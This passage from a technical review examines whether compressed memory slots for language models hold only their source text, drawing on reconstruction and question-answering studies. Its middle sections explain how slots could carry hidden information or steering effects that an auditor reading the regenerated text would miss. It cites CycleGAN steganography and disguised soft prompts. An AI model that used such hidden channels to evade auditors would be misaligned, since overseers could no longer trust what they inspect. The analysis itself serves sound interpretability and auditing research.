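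They designed two tests, each for one kind of error. *Knowledge overwriting* occurs when a model replaces a statement in the source with what it learned in training. For example, the source says that Einstein was born in France, but the copy says Germany. They used 1,954 passages with deliberately false statements to provoke this error, and for each passage they counted how often the answer agreed with the passage rather than the real world. *Semantic drift* is a change in who did what to whom, or in what a qualification applies to, as when "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice". To test for this, they had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, write 20 questions for each of 1,047 passages. The answerable questions required an answer in the exact words of the source.

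These are the results at a ratio of 4, with the question scores averaged over two datasets each:

| Compressor | BLEU | Correct answers, knowledge overwriting | Correct answers, semantic drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
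| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

In each family, the largest compressor has the best BLEU score and the worst answers. The pattern is similar at a compression ratio of 64, where reconstructions are generally poor. The largest Llama compressor has a higher BLEU score than the 3-billion-parameter one (0.33 to 0.29) but scores lower on both kinds of question (0.53 to 0.62 and 0.28 to 0.41).

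The interpretation of this result depends on whether the model answered from the slots or from the regenerated text. If it answered from the slots, the result would suggest that slots can be good for copying and bad for answering. If it answered from the regenerated text, that text must have been wrong wherever the answer was. Guo and colleagues don't explicitly state the procedure for the main experiment, but other details in the paper suggest that the model answered from the regenerated text. Their worked examples show a reconstructed sentence and then the answer that follows from it. They describe the exact-words rule as a way to penalise distortion "in the reconstructed context". To select the test questions, they had the reader regenerate each passage before they scored its answers. In a separate experiment on answering questions from retrieved documents, they say explicitly that the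 reader reconstructed the documents first.

The study is best understood as comparing two ways of grading a copy. BLEU counts matching word sequences wherever they occur, while the questions focus on a few words that carry a fact or a relation. The results are a reason to be cautious about BLEU, but they do not show that slots which yield an accurate copy fail when used.

The gap between BLEU and question accuracy is probably this large because the two scores come from different passages. One changed word in a 256-word passage lowers BLEU by about 0.01, so a score of 0.97 allows roughly three wrong words. On web text, Qwen3-32B got 40% of the semantic-drift questions wrong, and three wrong words could hardly cause eight wrong answers out of twenty. BLEU covers a large collection of web text, whereas the questions cover a small selection that Guo and colleagues chose to be difficult. They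 discarded a passage if all five Qwen compressors answered more than 80% of its questions correctly at a ratio of 16.

This filter can enlarge differences between compressors. Suppose that a large compressor fails on 10 passages out of 100 and the small ones fail on 2 of those 10. Discarding the 90 passages on which all the compressors succeed raises the failure rates from 10% and 2% to 100% and 20%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap grows from 8 to 80 percentage points. The filter used only Qwen compressors, so it cannot have singled out the failures of the large Llama compressors in this way, yet the Llama results show the same decline.

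The experiment with retrieved documents provides a check using established test sets. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, a model scored an F1 of 33 with the original documents and 9 without any. With documents regenerated from slots at a ratio of 4, it scored 24 when the compressor was Qwen3-0.6B, 17 with the 8-billion-parameter version and 15 with the 32-billion one. Larger compressors again did worse, and even the best copies lost more than a third of the gain from the original documents, despite BLEU scores around 0.95 on web text. There are no BLEU scores for the retrieved documents, so these copies may have scored poorly on that measure too.

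Larger compressors did worse, but the reason is less certain. A reader too weak for its compressor is not the main cause. When Guo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter Qwen compressor with a reader of the same size, at a ratio of 16, the pair answered fewer questions correctly on all four datasets than a 4-billion compressor with a 4-billion reader, even though its reconstruction score was higher (0.86 versus 0.79). They suggest that larger compressors' slots leave more plausible alternatives open. To support this, they found that the reader's predictions were more spread out over different tokens with such slots, and that greater spread was associated with more semantic drift. They regard these measurements as diagnostic, not as a full causal account.

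Two other factors might have damaged the larger compressors, and neither has much to do with size itself. All the compressors were trained with the same learning rate, which sets how large each correction is, and big models usually need a smaller one than little models do. The two biggest Llama compressors also came from models built to process images as well as text, with the image parts removed. The warning about BLEU holds in any case, because the score missed the errors whatever caused them.

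### What would support the completeness claim

The strongest evidence that the slots contain all the information in a text is an exact copy that the reader generates from the slots alone, using greedy decoding, when it could not have predicted the text. If the reader's weights are frozen and the text is new to it, the unpredictable parts can only have come from the slots. An exact copy also rules out errors such as a changed name or a reversed relation.

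Random text is unpredictable, but a trained compressor has never processed anything like it, so failure on it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Ordinary passages with altered names, numbers and relations are more suitable, because the compressor can handle the language but neither it nor the reader can predict the altered details. The false statements that Guo and colleagues used serve this purpose. An answer that matches the real world instead of the passage shows that a model has filled in a detail from what it learned in training.

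When copies are not exact, an average BLEU score or token accuracy is too coarse. A more useful report would give the share of texts copied without error, the accuracy on details the reader could not have predicted on its own, and the information gain alongside the cross-entropy without the slots, which shows how much information the slots could have supplied. It would also name the reader and describe how it generated the text, since either can change the result.

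By this standard, there is good evidence that the in-context autoencoder's slots keep what Llama-7b needs to write out a passage of ordinary prose up to about 300 tokens long. A cross-entropy below 0.05 would not have established this by itself, because it is measured with teacher forcing and the model could still get an important word wrong.

A failed copy is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the slots may lack the text or the model reading them may be unable to extract it. For example, Tarasov and colleagues got near-zero scores with greedy decoding from vectors that contained almost all of the text.

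## Why a perfect reconstruction can leave other content unseen

An exact copy of an unfamiliar text supports the claim that the slot contains the whole text (completeness), but it doesn't show whether the slot contains anything else (exclusivity). A good argument for exclusivity comes from information theory instead.

### The data-processing argument

Let X be the source text, Z the slots, and Y any fact outside the text, such as whether the receptionist's dentist is about to retire. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits it takes to settle Y. For someone who already has the text, the slots add this much information about Y:

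I(Z; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

That is the uncertainty that remains with the text alone, minus the uncertainty that remains with the text and the slots together.

If the compressor computes the slots from the text alone, then Z = f(X) for some fixed function f. Anyone who has the text and knows f can compute the slots, so receiving them as well removes no uncertainty about any Y, and I(Z; Y | X) = 0. The closely related data-processing inequality, I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), means that no computation on a text can increase the information it carries about something else. If the reader can also compute the text from the slots, the inequality holds in the other direction too, so the slots and the text carry exactly the same information about any Y.

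The premise looks true for some compressors, such as the in-context autoencoder. Its weights are fixed after training, and its only inputs are the passage and a set of memory tokens that is the same for every passage.

But the part of the argument about exclusivity depends entirely on knowing what went into the compressor, not on the exact copy. An auditor who has only the slots and the text regenerated from them can't use that part of the argument. Even where the premise is true, I(Z; Y | X) = 0 is a weaker statement than the exclusivity claim.

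### Inputs other than the text

If the compressor takes another input, U, besides the text, then Z = f(X, U), and the slots can carry information about U that the text lacks. AutoCompressors do this by design, because their inputs include earlier slots. So does any compressor that runs in the middle of a conversation, where its memory tokens can attend to a hidden instruction or the user's earlier messages as well as to the passage. The caller's remark about the dentist's retirement was such an input.

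The compressor's weights are also an input. The equation treats f as known, and therefore everything in the weights as well. A compressor could have been trained on data that included the dental practice's private letters, and learned to add news of the retirement to the slots for any message about the practice. Those slots would still be a fixed function of the text. Someone who knew the compressor's weights in full would get nothing from the slots beyond the message, but the reader has different weights and could get the news.

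Cramming starts from a random vector, so its result is not a function of the text alone. But that vector is unrelated to dentists or any other outside fact, so I(Z; Y | X) is still zero for such facts.

### Conclusions worked out in advance

The argument uses Shannon's measure of information, which doesn't account for how much computation is needed to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are close to useless to anyone else.

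Their alternative measure depends on who is making the prediction. Let V be a set of predictors, for instance all those that a certain kind of model can implement. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ P(Y | X) that any predictor in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that receive no input. The second quantity is the usable information that X provides about Y. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is limited, computation can increase it. For a language model that can't break the encryption, the encrypted messages provide almost no usable information about the plans and the decrypted ones provide plenty, although the two have the same Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles this with the data-processing inequality by pointing out that computation creates no new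 information here and only makes existing information more usable.

A reader is a limited predictor because it has a fixed number of layers for predicting each token. The compressor has its own layers and can do some of the computation beforehand. Suppose the passage is a year of someone's shopping lists, and the compressor infers from them that the shopper has diabetes. The slots could store that inference in a form the reader can use immediately, alongside everything needed to reproduce the lists. An auditor who has the reader regenerate the passage would get only the lists. The auditor might infer the diabetes, but could not tell from the regenerated text that the slots already contained the inference.

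*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of the measure, the usable information that one variable provides beyond another. Applied to slots and their source text, it is

I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z)

Suppose a reader can only guess the answer to a yes-or-no question from the shopping lists, but gets it right with certainty once it has the slots. The slots then provide one bit of usable information beyond the text, but zero bits by Shannon's measure. The exclusivity claim is about effects on the reader, so usable information is the better test of it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative", which explains why a reader and an auditor can get different amounts from the same slots. A form that suits the reader may be gibberish to everyone else.

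One published result looks at first like a counterexample to the data-processing argument. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) searched for pairs of vectors from which a frozen model produces a whole text in a single pass instead of token by token. In one experiment, they had a model write ten continuations of each of 50 book passages, then searched for vectors for the continuations. Vectors for continuations of the same passage were closer together than vectors for continuations of different passages. This held even when they compared only equally similar pairs of texts, whether they measured similarity by shared words or with a model trained to compare meanings. They concluded that the vectors contain "information beyond the information about the target sequence itself".

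In Shannon's sense, a continuation's vector can hardly contain information about the original passage that the continuation itself lacks, because the search for the vector never used that passage. (The search also used a second vector, but all the texts shared it, so it is unlikely to hold clues about any one of them.) Perhaps continuations of the same passage share names or settings that neither similarity measure picked up. Or perhaps the vectors represent the likely context more explicitly than the words do, which would be a small example of a conclusion worked out in advance.

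### Effects that are not information

Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, is never negative. They guarantee this by requiring V to include predictors that ignore the input, so extra input can't make predictions worse. Many models meet the requirement because training can set the weights on the input to zero.

A frozen reader cannot ignore the slots, because attention gives every earlier position a positive weight. The slots therefore always contribute to the result, and they may make it worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that usable information can be negative in individual cases, meaning the model would have done better to ignore the input. Tarasov and colleagues found that crammed vectors caused such harm even when the reader also had the original text.

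A slot can affect the reader without carrying information about anything. Suppose the slots for every passage share a component that makes the reader answer briefly. Because that component is constant, it has zero entropy and contains no information in Shannon's sense, so the data-processing argument does not cover it. It still changes what the reader does, so the exclusivity claim is false for those slots.

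### A slot with one bit to spare

For example, suppose a message has two bits, with all four messages equally likely, and the slot has three bits. The compressor copies the message into the slot's first two bits, and the regenerator prints those two and ignores the third. The reconstruction is therefore always perfect, whatever the third bit is.

| Third bit | Copy | Shannon information beyond the message | Effect on a reader that uses it |
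|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the two message bits differ, 0 if they match | Perfect | 0 bits | The reader can answer "Do they differ?" by looking at a single bit |
| 1 if the sender is a new customer, 0 if not | Perfect | 1 bit, if half of all senders are new | The reader can treat new customers differently |
| Always 1 | Perfect | 0 bits | The reader does whatever a 1 in that place triggers, such as answering in capitals |

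In the first row, the message 01 becomes the slot 011. The third bit records whether the first two differ, so it adds nothing for a reader who can compare them, and the data-processing argument is correct. But a reader that can look at only one bit before answering gets no usable information from the message about whether the bits differ, because either message bit alone leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. With the slot, the same reader can look at the third bit and get one full bit of usable information.

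In the second row, the message 01 becomes 010 or 011 depending on the sender. The regenerator prints 01 in both cases. Testing more messages wouldn't reveal the third bit, because it never affects the output.

Greedy decoding can hide some of a slot's content, even though the language model has no bit that it skips when it copies. It always picks the most probable token, so a slot can change in many ways that shift the probabilities, and the copy will be identical as long as the same token ranks first at each step.

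### How much room there is

Exact copying puts a limit on what else a slot can hold. If the text can be computed from the slots, the entropy of the slots is the entropy of the text plus whatever still varies among slots for the same text. With C for the slots' total capacity in bits,

H(Z | X) = H(Z) − H(X) ≤ C − H(X)

In the small example this is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and the second row of the table uses all of it.

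The capacity limit of real slots is so high that it hardly restricts what they can hold. The in-context autoencoder turns 512 tokens into 128 slots. With 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers in each slot, the total capacity is 128 × 4,096 × 16, or about 8.4 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most log₂ 32,000 bits, or about 15, so the passage takes up at most about 7,700 bits, less than a thousandth of the capacity. Ordinary prose takes up even less. In one of Tarasov and colleagues' experiments, the model SmolLM2-1.7B averaged 3.73 bits per token when predicting 512-token book passages, or about 1,900 bits per passage.

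However, the raw figure greatly overstates how much the vector can usefully hold. It counts every pattern of bits as a separate message, even when patterns differ only in the last digits of a few numbers and the difference has no noticeable effect on the reader. Kuratov and colleagues compared the theoretical capacity of a single vector with what cramming achieves. For Llama-3.1-8B, 65,536 raw bits should be enough for about 3,860 tokens from its larger vocabulary, but a crammed vector added only about 1,090 correct predictions on book passages, or 28% of that. Even 28% is an overestimate, because it counts a full 17 bits for each token when most words in a book are easier to guess. Measured by information gain, the vector used about 7% of its raw bits. Storing the same 1,568 tokens as plain characters takes only about 0.8 times as much space as the vector.

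Even a small fraction of the raw capacity leaves a lot of room. Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and they estimate that, for Llama-3.1-8B, 128 vectors could hold all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens. They extrapolated a long way, from a trend measured with at most 32 vectors on two much smaller models, the larger of which had already begun to fall short of it. The estimate also applies to vectors found by a lengthy search, and a compressor that works in one pass can use far less of the capacity. But even if the estimate is 100 times too high, 128 vectors would still have room for two 512-token passages.

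None of this shows that the slot's spare capacity holds anything. If the passage is the compressor's only input, the compressor can store there only what it can compute from the passage and its own weights, and it may store nothing useful.

### Many slots for the same text

With so much spare capacity, many different slots should be able to reproduce the same text, and cramming confirms this. Kuratov and colleagues repeatedly compressed the same 64-token passages from government reports, starting from a new random point each time and continuing until the copy was perfect. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Almost no two vectors for the same passage scored above 0.8. These scores also overlapped considerably with those for different passages, so similarity often would not show whether two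 vectors stood for the same text.

Tarasov and colleagues ran the search from the same starting point with different learning rates and collected the cases in which two or more runs reproduced the same text perfectly. There were about 200 to 240 such cases for each of four models, drawn from ten texts at various lengths. The final vectors were about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from one another as they were, on average, from their starting point. Their displacements from that point were close to perpendicular, with cosines between 0.04 and 0.24. Two perpendicular displacements of equal length would end 1.41 times as far apart as each was from the start, and the distances here were greater mostly because the displacements differed in length. Yet the vectors were equally good, with information gains that differed by only 1% or 2%.

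It is less clear how these solutions relate to one another. Kuratov and colleagues tested vectors on the straight line between two solutions for the same text, and in every case they examined, some of those vectors reproduced the text with errors. Mezentsev and Oseledets got the same result with their one-pass method, but they could also connect the solutions by curved paths, at most 1.2 times as long as the straight line, along which the model still reproduced the text. In their setting, vectors for the same text were also almost always closer together than vectors for different texts. So how scattered the solutions are depends partly on how the model has to use the vector.

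A perfect copy of the source text determines very little about the slot it came from, so it cannot show that the slot contains only that text. If a sender can choose among K slots that all regenerate the same text, and a receiver can tell those slots apart, the choice conveys log₂ K bits that do not appear in the copy. The slot's spare room can therefore carry information and is more than an artifact of numerical precision.

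The differences between these vectors come from random starts and learning rates, so they are not evidence that the vectors contain anything else of interest. None of these comparisons tested whether vectors for the same text lead to different behaviour on other tasks. A trained compressor also wouldn't show this variation, because it computes the same slots every time it receives the same passage. But the copying score can't explain why training led it to those particular slots, since any others that reproduce the passage would have scored just as high.

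### Two precedents

Image translation provides a case in which networks did use such room, although nobody intended it. CycleGAN is a method for learning to turn one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into maps. It trains one network, F, to turn photographs into maps and another, G, to turn maps into photographs. Other networks check that the results look realistic, and a further loss penalises the difference between an image and its round trip:

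‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y a map. The hope was that F would represent the content of the photograph in the features of the map, with a building becoming a building-shaped block. But a map has flat areas of colour and leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so a faithful round trip ought to be impossible. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) reports how the networks managed it anyway. F hid the missing detail in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern that a person can hardly see, and G used the pattern to restore the photograph. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains in a recent account of the case, this satisfied the round-trip loss without F having to learn the intended translation.

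The parallel with memory slots needs some care, because in CycleGAN the reconstruction revealed the hidden information. The restored photograph was too detailed to have come from an ordinary map, and it was the map's appearance that misled people. Someone who judges a slot by its regenerated text is like a person looking at the map, not like the network that decodes it. The regenerated text is one view of the slot, and it may not show a faint signal that matters to another process. The case also shows that hidden content doesn't require a hostile designer, since ordinary training will put information wherever it lowers the loss. Training is less likely to hide extra content in a slot when the compressor only has to support copying, because nothing beyond the text would lower the loss, and more likely when it also has to support answering questions or predicting later text.

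A second precedent involves language models and deliberate construction. *Prompt Waywardness*, which showed that the nearest words to a soft prompt are a poor guide to what it does, set out to make them as misleading as possible. The model was a frozen GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and the tasks were five kinds of classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each task, the researchers chose 62 unrelated texts, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 of them random sentences. They then trained soft prompts with the loss

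task loss + γ · (distance from the embeddings of the unrelated text)

where γ sets how strongly the second term counts. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words of the resulting prompts overlapped with the unrelated text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2% compared with unrestricted prompts. On the fifth task the overlap was 86% and the loss of accuracy 2.3%. One prompt read as a line of computer code for keeping a number within limits, and it classified film reviews about as well as an unrestricted prompt. Prompts tied to an accurate description of their task did no better than prompts tied to irrelevant text.

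*Prompt Waywardness* explains this by noting that each word is the nearest one for a whole region of the vector space, so infinitely many vectors map to it. A deep model can respond quite differently to two vectors in the same region. The paper warns that someone could use this to disguise a prompt that ranks job applicants in a way that discriminates against a minority, because its nearest words would describe something harmless.

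Regenerating the text is a much better way to read a slot than listing its nearest words, because it uses the whole model and the text it produces really is in the slots. But it has the same weakness: many slots produce the same output. The experiment also shows how easy it can be to satisfy one reading and do something else as well. These results can't settle whether a slot can just as easily produce one text on request and steer the reader in another direction, since nobody in the study had GPT-2 write anything out.

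### Whether a frozen reader or a tighter limit helps

The two CycleGAN networks trained together, so they could develop a private code. A frozen reader can't develop one with the compressor, because its weights date from before the compressor existed. The compressor has to work with responses the reader already has.

Freezing the language model that reads the slots does restrict what they can do, but even a frozen model can respond in many ways. It can follow instructions, change its style and draw on whatever its context suggests. Training a compressor amounts to searching for vectors that produce the desired responses. GPT-2 was frozen in the waywardness experiments, and the search still found prompts that read as one thing and did another. Freezing the model can even increase what the slots have to carry, as it did when Ge and colleagues tuned the in-context autoencoder to respond to prompts.

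The other remedy is to give the slot no spare capacity. If the slot in the small example had two bits instead of three, perfect copies of all four messages would require exactly one slot value for each message, so the value for a given message could not vary with the sender. In this case the copy is evidence for part of the exclusivity claim, because C − H(X) is zero.

Real compressors are far from this point. Even with one bit per number instead of sixteen, the 128 slots would have 68 times the capacity that 512 tokens could need. A high compression ratio can also be misleading. A single 500xCompressor slot can replace several hundred tokens, but its keys and values take up about a million bits. In a related set-up, Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a learned vector at every layer and got perfect reconstructions of 8,192 tokens, the longest text that fitted in their hardware's memory.

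Fewer slot vectors can reproduce a text as its length approaches the most a vector can store. Tarasov and colleagues took a two-dimensional slice of the vector space around the path of each search and measured how much of it gave more than 90% correct tokens. That share shrank about a hundredfold between the start of the search and the longest text the vector could store. But the slice reveals little about the thousands of other dimensions, and only a long search gets this close to the limit. The in-context autoencoder's copies of long passages had already become much worse at eight tokens per slot. At present, a compressor that packed in enough text to exclude other content would copy that text poorly.

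Even a slot with no spare room can hold a conclusion worked out in advance. Suppose a two-bit slot stores a two-bit message. The slot's first bit is the first bit of the message, and its second bit is 1 if the two message bits differ and 0 if they match. The regenerator can recover all four possible messages perfectly, since flipping the first bit whenever the slot's second bit is 1 gives the second message bit. It needs both slot bits to do this, so neither is spare. Yet a reader that looks only at the slot's second bit can tell whether the message bits differ, which it could not tell from any single bit of the message.

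## When question answering and reconstruction come apart

If memory slots keep everything in a passage, a model should be able to answer questions from them about as well as from the passage itself. Several groups have tested the same compressors on both copying and question answering, and found that some copy poorly but give decent answers, while others copy almost perfectly but give disappointing answers. The two tests often differ in more than the task, so these results may not show what the slots contain.

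### One slot instead of sixteen

Li and colleagues tested 500xCompressor, which stores up to 500 tokens as keys and values, with 16 slots and with one. They measured how well it copied new scientific abstracts. They tested question answering with questions about such abstracts, similar to the training questions, and with five established question sets about other kinds of text.

| Test | Passage length (tokens) | Full text | 16 slots | 1 slot |
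|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying abstracts, ROUGE-2 | 96 to 480 | | 73.1 | 29.0 |
| Questions about abstracts, F1 | 96 to 480 | 55.8 | 41.1 | 29.8 |
| RelationExtraction, F1 | 39 on average | 71.2 | 68.5 | 63.5 |
| NaturalQuestions, F1 | 258 on average | 66.3 | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| RACE, F1 | 369 on average | 39.6 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| TextbookQA, F1 | 729 on average | 45.2 | 30.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | 955 on average | 63.8 | 43.8 | 54.6 |
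| Average of the last five | | 57.2 | 42.7 | 42.3 |

With one slot, the regenerated text is much worse, and so are the answers to questions about abstracts. But the average score on the other five question sets barely changes, and the TriviaQA score rises by eleven points. Li and colleagues present the small change in the average as a sign of robustness to higher compression.

The rise on TriviaQA is suspicious because its questions are general knowledge, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can answer many of them without a passage. Li and colleagues did not run a baseline with no passage. The nearest substitute is their test of LLMLingua-2, a hard compressor that deletes the tokens it rates as least useful. The reader scored 56.1 on TriviaQA when LLMLingua-2 kept 16 tokens out of up to 500, and 56.2 when it kept 8, so it was probably answering mostly from what it learned in training.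 On RelationExtraction, where the passage matters more, going from 16 tokens to 8 lowered the score from 57.8 to 37.9.

If the reader can score about 56 on TriviaQA unaided, the single slot did not improve its score and the 16 slots lowered it. The same may be true of TextbookQA, where LLMLingua-2 scored about 29 at both settings and the slots scored about 30. These are the only two sets whose average passage is longer than the 500 tokens the compressor can take, and the paper does not explain what happened to the excess text. On each of the other three sets, going from 16 slots to one lowered the score by four to five points.

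TriviaQA also affects the headline result. Li and colleagues report that, across all six question sets, 16 slots retain 74.5% of the full-text F1 and one slot retains 70.6%. Without TriviaQA, those figures become 76% and 67%, so the gap between them more than doubles.

### Slots that changed between the tests

The second stage of training, on question answering, changes the compressor's weights. Li and colleagues do not state when they measured copying. If they measured it after the first stage, the copies and the answers came from slots produced by different weights, and the second stage of training alone could explain a difference between the two scores.

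The two versions of the compressor also differed in training. The one-slot version had 103,800 steps of copying and 10,000 of question answering, while the 16-slot version had 42,000 and 20,000. Twice as much training on questions about abstracts may have helped the 16-slot version on abstracts and made it less suited to everything else, which could explain part of the pattern in the table.

Fine-tuning visibly changed the answers. For 96-token abstracts, the reader gave exactly the reference answer to 25.6% of questions when it had 16 slots, but to only 12.4% when it had the full text and an instruction to output just the answer. The slots cannot contain more information about the abstract than the full text does, and the F1 score was slightly lower with slots (60.5 against 64.4). They seem to have supplied the expected form of answer, a short phrase copied from the text. This is fairly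 direct evidence against the exclusivity claim for these slots.

Copies and answers can also disagree about the same passage. Li and colleagues print a pure mathematics abstract with the models' copies of it and some of their answers to questions about it. The in-context autoencoder's copy correctly mentions a field of positive characteristic, but its answer gives "positive characteristic zero", which is a contradiction. 500xCompressor's copy says "logarithmic de Rham-Witt complexes" where the abstract has "sheaves", but its answer to a question about that sentence correctly gives "sheaves". So the model that reads the slots does not work out its answers from the text it would have written as a copy. The same slots may have given different results for different requests, or the slots themselves may have differed, depending again on when each test took place.

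### Gist without wording

A single slot might also keep a passage's topic and main facts while losing its wording. The questions about abstracts are the best test of this in Li and colleagues' data, because the abstracts are too recent to be in the reader's training data. Going from 16 slots to one lowers F1 by 28% and exact match by 56%, from 13.9 to 6.1. This pattern would appear if the slot kept only the gist, since F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. It would also appear if the reader guessed from the question and the typical wording of abstracts.

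Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, testing several kinds of task at several compression ratios. They continued training Llama-3.1-8B so that it could write and read its own slots, which they call gist tokens. The model works through a long text in segments of 2,048 tokens and keeps only the slots from each completed segment. In their best design, the slots consist of keys and values and sit at regular intervals among the words. To find out what the slots preserve, Deng and colleagues trained a separate 8-billion-parameter decoder to recover from each slot the few tokens it stands for.

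| Compression ratio | Tokens recovered | Exact recall | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions about long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.9 | 61.8 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 77.3% | 40.6 | 60.6 | 40.3 |
| 8 | 39.9% | 26.9 | 57.6 | 40.2 |
| 16 | 19.3% | 13.8 | 55.4 | 40.4 |

Scores on exact-recall tasks, which require the model to repeat a specific item from a long text, fall along with the share of tokens the decoder recovers. At a compression ratio of 16, the decoder gets four out of five tokens wrong, but the model answers questions about long documents as well as it did at a ratio of 4.

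Some of that stability does not come from the slots. Deng and colleagues also tested two designs that place all the slots at the end of each segment. These designs scored only 11 to 14 on exact recall at every ratio, so their slots seem to preserve little detail. Yet they scored about 50 on questions with retrieved documents and about 35 on questions about long documents. A model can apparently reach those scores using its own knowledge, vague information about the text, and the latest segment, which is still ordinary text when the model answers. The best design's slots therefore account for perhaps five to ten points. But those points remain even when much of the wording is lost, which supports the gist interpretation better than anything in the 500xCompressor results.

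Deng and colleagues describe three ways in which their slots fail, and two of them fit this interpretation. To test the first, "lost if surprise", they hid a sentence in a document, such as one naming someone's special food. At a compression ratio of 8, the model recalled the food 50.7% of the time if the sentence was about the document's own subject, and 35.8% of the time if it was about an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a ratio of 4 there was no difference, so the slots seem to retain on-topic material better only when space is short. To test the second, "lost along the way", they had the model repeat a 32-digit identifier. It got the first eight digits right in 77% of cases but the whole identifier in only 38%. Ordinary language models that could attend to the identifier directly did equally well on the first eight digits and on all 32.

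In the other failure, "lost by the boundary", the model predicts text worst just after a segment ends, when it has only slots to go on. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average score was 47.5 when the prompt was 3,072 tokens long and the last 1,024 were still text, but 31.2 when the prompt was exactly one segment and the model had already replaced all of it with slots. When a model has both slots and text, its score can therefore depend heavily on the text.

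### Whether practice in copying helps

The experiments so far test whether slots that support good copies also support good answers. Liu and colleagues address a separate question, whether training a compressor to copy makes its slots better for answering, and argue that it often does not. Their method, Semantic-Anchor Compression, uses tokens from the passage itself instead of adding memory tokens. It picks tokens at even intervals, marks them with a learned vector, lets all tokens attend in both directions, and uses the keys and values at the marked tokens as slots.

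They pretrained versions of this compressor, and of 500xCompressor, on different objectives. Every version then had the same 20,000 steps of fine-tuning on question answering, with a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama as the reader. These are the average F1 scores on six question sets of the kinds used in fine-tuning:

| Compressor | Pretraining objective | Ratio 5 | Ratio 15 | Ratio 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
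| Semantic anchors | Continuation only | 63.63 | 54.95 | 46.37 |
| Semantic anchors | Continuation and copying | 62.04 | 51.73 | 44.69 |
| Semantic anchors | Copying only | 56.55 | 49.93 | 43.95 |
| 500xCompressor | Continuation only | 53.23 | 49.76 | 44.46 |
| 500xCompressor | Continuation and copying | 55.26 | 49.35 | 43.19 |

For semantic anchors, the versions rank in the same order at every compression ratio and on six question sets unlike those used in fine-tuning. The version trained only on copying does worst, although it copied text with a BLEU score of 99.94 before fine-tuning. For 500xCompressor, copying practice raises the score by two points at a ratio of 5, lowers it by about one point at 51, and makes almost no difference on the unfamiliar question sets. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that copying practice may not be essential, but the table does not show that it is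 harmful in general.

They offer two explanations for why copying practice harms semantic anchors. One is that the slots have limited room, and copying fills it with words that aren't needed to answer any question. If so, copying practice should do more damage as slots become scarcer. The damage is 1.6 points at a compression ratio of 5, 3.2 at 15 and 1.7 at 51, which shows little trend.

The other explanation is that copying interferes with learning to predict the continuation. Liu and colleagues infer this from the gradients of the copying and continuation losses. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was high at the very beginning of training but soon dropped to around zero, which means the two directions were close to perpendicular.

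But perpendicular gradients do not imply a conflict. Suppose that training takes a step of size η to reduce the copying loss. To a first approximation, the continuation loss after the step is

L_cont(θ − η g_copy) ≈ L_cont(θ) − η (g_copy · g_cont)

where θ stands for the weights and g for the gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, the last term is zero, and the step neither helps nor harms. A real conflict would give a negative cosine. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular anyway. The measurement does show that copying and prediction soon call for different changes to the compressor, so practice in one is not practice in the other. Any harm must come about less directly. For example, the training procedure limits the total size of each step, so a large copying gradient leaves less room for the continuation gradient.

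*Latent Context Compilation* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) offers stronger evidence against copying alone. For each text, the method trains a new small adapter to compress the text into slots, then discards the adapter and keeps the slots. One part of the training has the frozen reader repeat the text from the slots. The other part gives the reader random instructions unrelated to the text, and trains the slots so that the reader responds much as it would with the full text.

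With only the copying part of the training, the score on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, was zero on a scale of 0 to 5, below the 0.30 the reader scores with no text at all. Li and colleagues describe the result as a "parrot" that can repeat the text but no longer follows instructions. This is probably because every training example had the same task, and slots could satisfy it perfectly by making the reader recite the text whatever the request. Adding 1,000 unrelated instructions raised the score to 1.89.

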